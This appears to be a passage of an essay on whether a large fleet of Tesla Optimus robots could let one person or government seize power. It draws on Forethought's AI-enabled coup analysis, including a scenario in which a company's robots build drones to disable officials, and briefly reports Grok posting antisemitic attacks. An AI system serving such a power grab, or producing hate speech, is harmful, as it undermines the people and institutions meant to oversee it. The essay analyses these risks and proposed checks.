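Part of Dow's objection was to Musk personally and to his politics. The Autopian's *Tesla’s Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What’s Most Important* objected more broadly that nobody should have a trillion dollars or a robot army. Musk cannot answer that by pointing to his good intentions, because the objection applies to anyone, however well-intentioned.

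Two politicians also focused on owners. Brad Lander, New York City's comptroller, said Musk's pay award would "revive the era of robber barons" (Ewing, 2025, *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote on Elon Musk's Pay*). Senator Bernie Sanders, in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, named Musk among a handful of very rich men who are shaping AI and robotics without democratic input. Sanders also worried about governments, asking whether leaders would go to war more readily if they would lose robots instead of human soldiers.

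Wired, as quoted by The Autopian, called the remark Musk's "most threatening argument for a gigantic payday yet". He made it about two weeks before shareholders voted on the award, which suggests it was a bargaining line. Musk's supporters told Ewing that threatening to walk away is a normal way to negotiate, and they took the remark as a wish to keep the robots out of the wrong hands. He had been asking for 25% of the votes since January 2024, so he may well have been sincere as well as bargaining. His motive doesn't affect whether a huge fleet of robots would be dangerous.

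Fear of the robots themselves is clearer in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, an August 2026 column by the Hong Kong technology commentator Francis Fong. It responds to Musk's estimate that autonomous systems and robots have a 10 to 20% chance of annihilating humanity. Fong reported calls for hardwired kill switches and for rival AI companies to review each other's work. A local stop is at least meant to address the danger Fong discusses, but it does little about the one Dow raises.

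### What Musk has said about armed robots

Musk does not appear to have explained what he meant by "army". He usually describes Optimus as labour, which would make an army just a very large workforce. At the December 2026 shareholder meeting, he again predicted "universal high income" once robots do most physical work.

Musk's comments on armed robots have been brief and inconclusive. In December 2023, a visual effects channel released a computer-generated video of an Optimus holding a gun. Musk replied, "We could make it real, but…", and Benzinga's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Reacts To Video Featuring Gun-Wielding Optimus Robot* reported that he was concerned about scaling up the robot. In August 2024, an X user asked him whether robotic soldiers would become a reality, and he said yes, according to Moomoo. He also agreed with a user who expected companies to make humanoid killer robots, but he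 did not say that Tesla would be one of them.

At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, Musk suggested giving convicted criminals a free Optimus instead of a prison sentence. He said the robot would "follow you around and stop you doing crime" (The Independent, *Elon Musk says Tesla’s robot could follow people around to stop crime*, 2025). He called this a more humane way to contain future crime.

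Musk's suggestion that Optimus could follow offenders conflicts with one version of his safety promise, that anyone can stop the robot by telling it to stop. The offender could then stop it too, making it useless as a guard. To use Optimus this way, Tesla would have to deny that control to the offender, the person most likely to need protection from the robot. As of December 2026, Musk does not appear to have publicly ruled out police or military use.

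### Four premises

For Optimus to concentrate power in the way that Dow fears, four things would have to be true together:

1. Very large numbers of the robots exist.
2. They can exert force, or they can replace people whose cooperation a ruler needs.
3. One party can direct them all through software.
4. Nobody can check that party.

A million robots that could only fold laundry would meet the condition on numbers but would not threaten anyone. If the robots were more capable but answered to a million different owners, they would be a problem for the police but would not give one person power over a country.

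### Orders that people can refuse

Much of the argument depends on the clause about replacing people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out the reasoning in the most detail. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fire, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, so a ruler needs many willing supporters. If AI systems did these jobs and were loyal to one person, that person would no longer have to persuade anybody. Strikes would also lose their force, because machines could do the strikers' work.

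Forethought writes about AI generally, and especially about military systems, including autonomous weapons, drones and robots that replace soldiers. It mentions humanoids mainly when estimating that the running cost of one could fall from about $18 an hour to below $1. Forethought also assumes that AI will surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Its argument is therefore not a forecast about Optimus, though one of its scenarios comes close to one.

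In that scenario, a company that develops AI has come to own a great many factories, along with general-purpose robots to work in them. The government moves to split the company up, and its chief executive responds by having the robots mass-produce tiny drones, which put important officials and military commanders out of action. Tom Davidson, one of the report's authors, calls this kind of threat "self-built hard power", according to the summary of an interview by Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow…*.

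The general-purpose robots in this scenario are dangerous because they can build weapons without human workers, who might refuse or warn the authorities. The robots never fight anyone themselves. If Forethought is right, a robot that can work unsupervised in a factory is already most of what the scenario requires, and its ability to win a fight matters little.

However, developers can choose how obedient a robot is. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and it recommends that developers train them to follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise. Tesla could do the same with Optimus. This would be compatible with Musk's local stop, because a robot that refuses illegal orders to act can still obey every order to stop. But a robot often won't have enough information to judge whether an order is legal. For example, a robot that fits small motors to plastic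 frames may be unable to tell whether it is making toys or weapons.

### How many robots, and how capable?

Tesla's planned capacity would be enough to produce robots in serious numbers. At its full rate, Fremont would make 1 million robots a year, compared with about 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces. But that capacity falls far short of Musk's larger promises. *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (Phillips, 2026) reported his claim that a billion humanoids will outproduce all of humanity within a decade. Tesla's two planned lines, at full capacity, would need about 90 years to build that many. To build them in ten years, the world's factories would have to make more humanoids each year than they now make cars and trucks.

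Outside forecasts are lower but still large. Barclays expects a market of $200 billion by 2035 and Morgan Stanley expects $5 trillion by 2050, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a CNN article from December 2026. Both can be right if the market grows by about 24% a year between those dates. If the Barclays figure is for annual sales and a robot costs $20,000 to $30,000, it amounts to 7 to 10 million robots a year from all makers, about as many as Tesla hopes to make in Texas alone.

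Roboticists have better reasons for doubt than market forecasters have for confidence, at least about humanoids:

- **Touch.** Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay that robots will not learn dexterity from videos of people, because a video contains no record of what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors.
- **Speed.** Chris Walti, who once led the Optimus team at Tesla, said in 2025 that most factory work is highly repetitive and rewards speed, so a humanoid is the wrong shape for it.
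- **Cost.** RJ Scaringe, the head of the electric car maker Rivian, told CNN that every degree of freedom needs its own motor, actuator, gearbox and motor drive. By that count, two hands with 22 degrees of freedom each need 44 sets before the robot has arms or legs. Scaringe also chairs a company that builds legless factory robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

CNN's article connects these difficulties to Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they can match a one-year-old at walking and grasping. The obvious reply is that AI is improving rapidly. Since Hans Moravec described the problem in 1988, AI has gone from losing at chess to writing most kinds of software, and anyone who predicted in the past few years that progress would stall would have been badly wrong. This progress helps robots plan and understand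 instructions, but it helps less with fingers that wear out or the shortage of recorded touch data.

Another reason not to be too reassured by clumsy robots is that they could improve after being sold. If Tesla sold a million robots that could do only simple tasks, and its AI later became much better, an over-the-air update could make the robots already in homes and warehouses more capable, up to the limits of their hardware. Buyers who had considered them harmless would then have to reassess the risk.

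The sceptics mostly argue that a humanoid is a worse buy than a wheeled robot, which would be bad for Tesla's shareholders. But a fleet of wheeled robots could replace workers or build drones just as well. The sceptics' objections therefore make it less likely that Optimus will be the machine that concentrates power, but they barely change the danger from other robots.

### When customers own the robots

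Tesla will own the first large fleet, but it plans to sell most later robots. A customer who owns a robot decides where it is kept, can lock it away, and can sue if Tesla misuses it. Even then, Tesla can still send the robot new software. A customer would be independent of Tesla only if the robot kept working after the customer refused updates and Tesla could not install them anyway.

Spreading the robots among many owners helps less than one might expect, because a large number could still be in one place. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, or a few thousand soldiers, where they could keep other forces from intervening. About 2% of Americans live in the Washington area, so if Americans owned a million robots in proportion to population, some 20,000 would be there. That would still be far from enough for a coup, since the robots would be unarmed and mostly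 indoors, and the real army would be nearby.

The chatbot Grok, which Musk plans to put into Optimus, offers a small example of central direction. In July 2025 Grok posted attacks on Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed most of the posts and said it would block hate speech, and Musk restated his plan for Optimus the next day, as Fortune (2025) reported. A fault in one model showed up in conversations with many users, and one company could correct it for all of them. A similar fault in Optimus would make the robot offensive if Grok only handles conversation, but it could injure people if Grok also chooses what the robot does.

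### Rivals, pledges and the state

Musk expects "many other companies" to make humanoids (RedState, 2025). Figure, an American startup that had raised more than $700 million (Fortune, 2025), put a humanoid in the White House in March 2026, and Amazon and Nvidia made new moves into robotics the same month, according to a press report quoted by Hot Air (2026). Competition would keep Tesla from owning every robot and give unhappy customers other suppliers, but it would not restrain the robots Tesla had already sold. Forethought thinks a single dominant AI project would be much more dangerous than several, but still sees a serious risk with several, because each company's leaders could misuse their own systems.

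In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software behind them, and not to help others do so. Fortune (2022) reported that they encouraged other companies to do the same. Tesla, which had shown its first Optimus prototypes six days earlier, was not among the six.

The pledge is voluntary, and it addresses a narrower danger than the one Forethought describes. According to The Robot Report, Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, was worried about individuals attaching weapons to robots they had bought, and wanted laws against it. Within two months, a Chinese company had shown a robot dog with a machine gun on its back, as Michigan Tech (2022) noted. Even a maker that kept the pledge could sell unarmed robots that break strikes or follow people. Tesla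 should still sign it, since a company that plans only to sell robots as workers would give up very little.

The state is a much stronger check. A government has courts, police and soldiers, and it could forbid Tesla to send updates or could itself take over the servers that send them. As long as human soldiers greatly outmatch the robots, an open attempt to seize power with Optimus would fail. But a government might hesitate to confront Musk over something less dramatic. Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026), an interview with the historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff, refers to governments' "deep reliance" on his companies. If hospitals, farms and warehouses came to depend on Optimus as well, Musk could put pressure on a government just by threatening to switch the robots off, without any robot having to disobey a law or touch anyone.

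Governments may also misuse the robots. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A law that gave a president emergency control over every Optimus would remove Musk's power over them but create a worse problem. Forethought instead recommends dividing control so that no single person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

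### Is Musk a better steward than the alternatives?

Musk replies that no individual can halt the AI race. In an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, he said that he could therefore only watch or take part, and that taking part might at least let him steer it. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) published the exchange in Chinese. His supporters make a similar case about Tesla, arguing that someone will build millions of humanoids and that a founder who has worried about AI for years is a safer owner than whichever investors happen to hold the shares.

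This deserves to be taken seriously because shareholders change, most of them bought Tesla to make money, and a new majority could install a chief executive who never thinks about safety. Musk has also made some concrete proposals, such as his suggestion in July 2026 that rival AI companies review each other's most advanced models, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

But the argument holds only if Musk's participation makes things safer than they would otherwise be, and his record is mixed. He helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because he was worried about AI, but TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* pointed out that his efforts ended up speeding up AI's development. Tesla may be speeding up the development of humanoids in the same way. Several of its rivals would probably have built them anyway, but perhaps more slowly and in smaller numbers.

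It also assumes that worrying about safety leads to good decisions about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk is "more confused than ever about alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Whether or not Mowshowitz is right, the evidence on Optimus is disappointing. In 2022 Musk promised an unchangeable stop, a safeguard he could have delivered without any extra votes, and Tesla has still not shown that it exists.

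There are options beyond trusting Musk or the shareholders. Outside inspectors could test the robots, and a law could limit the instructions any owner may send them. These limits would protect the public from the careless successor Musk says he fears, and they would also apply to Musk. If he is the safer steward, they should rarely interfere with his plans.

Musk's own forecast weakens the case further. In the July interview, he predicted that in ten years humans will no longer be in control. If he is right, it will hardly matter by 2036 who holds Tesla's votes.
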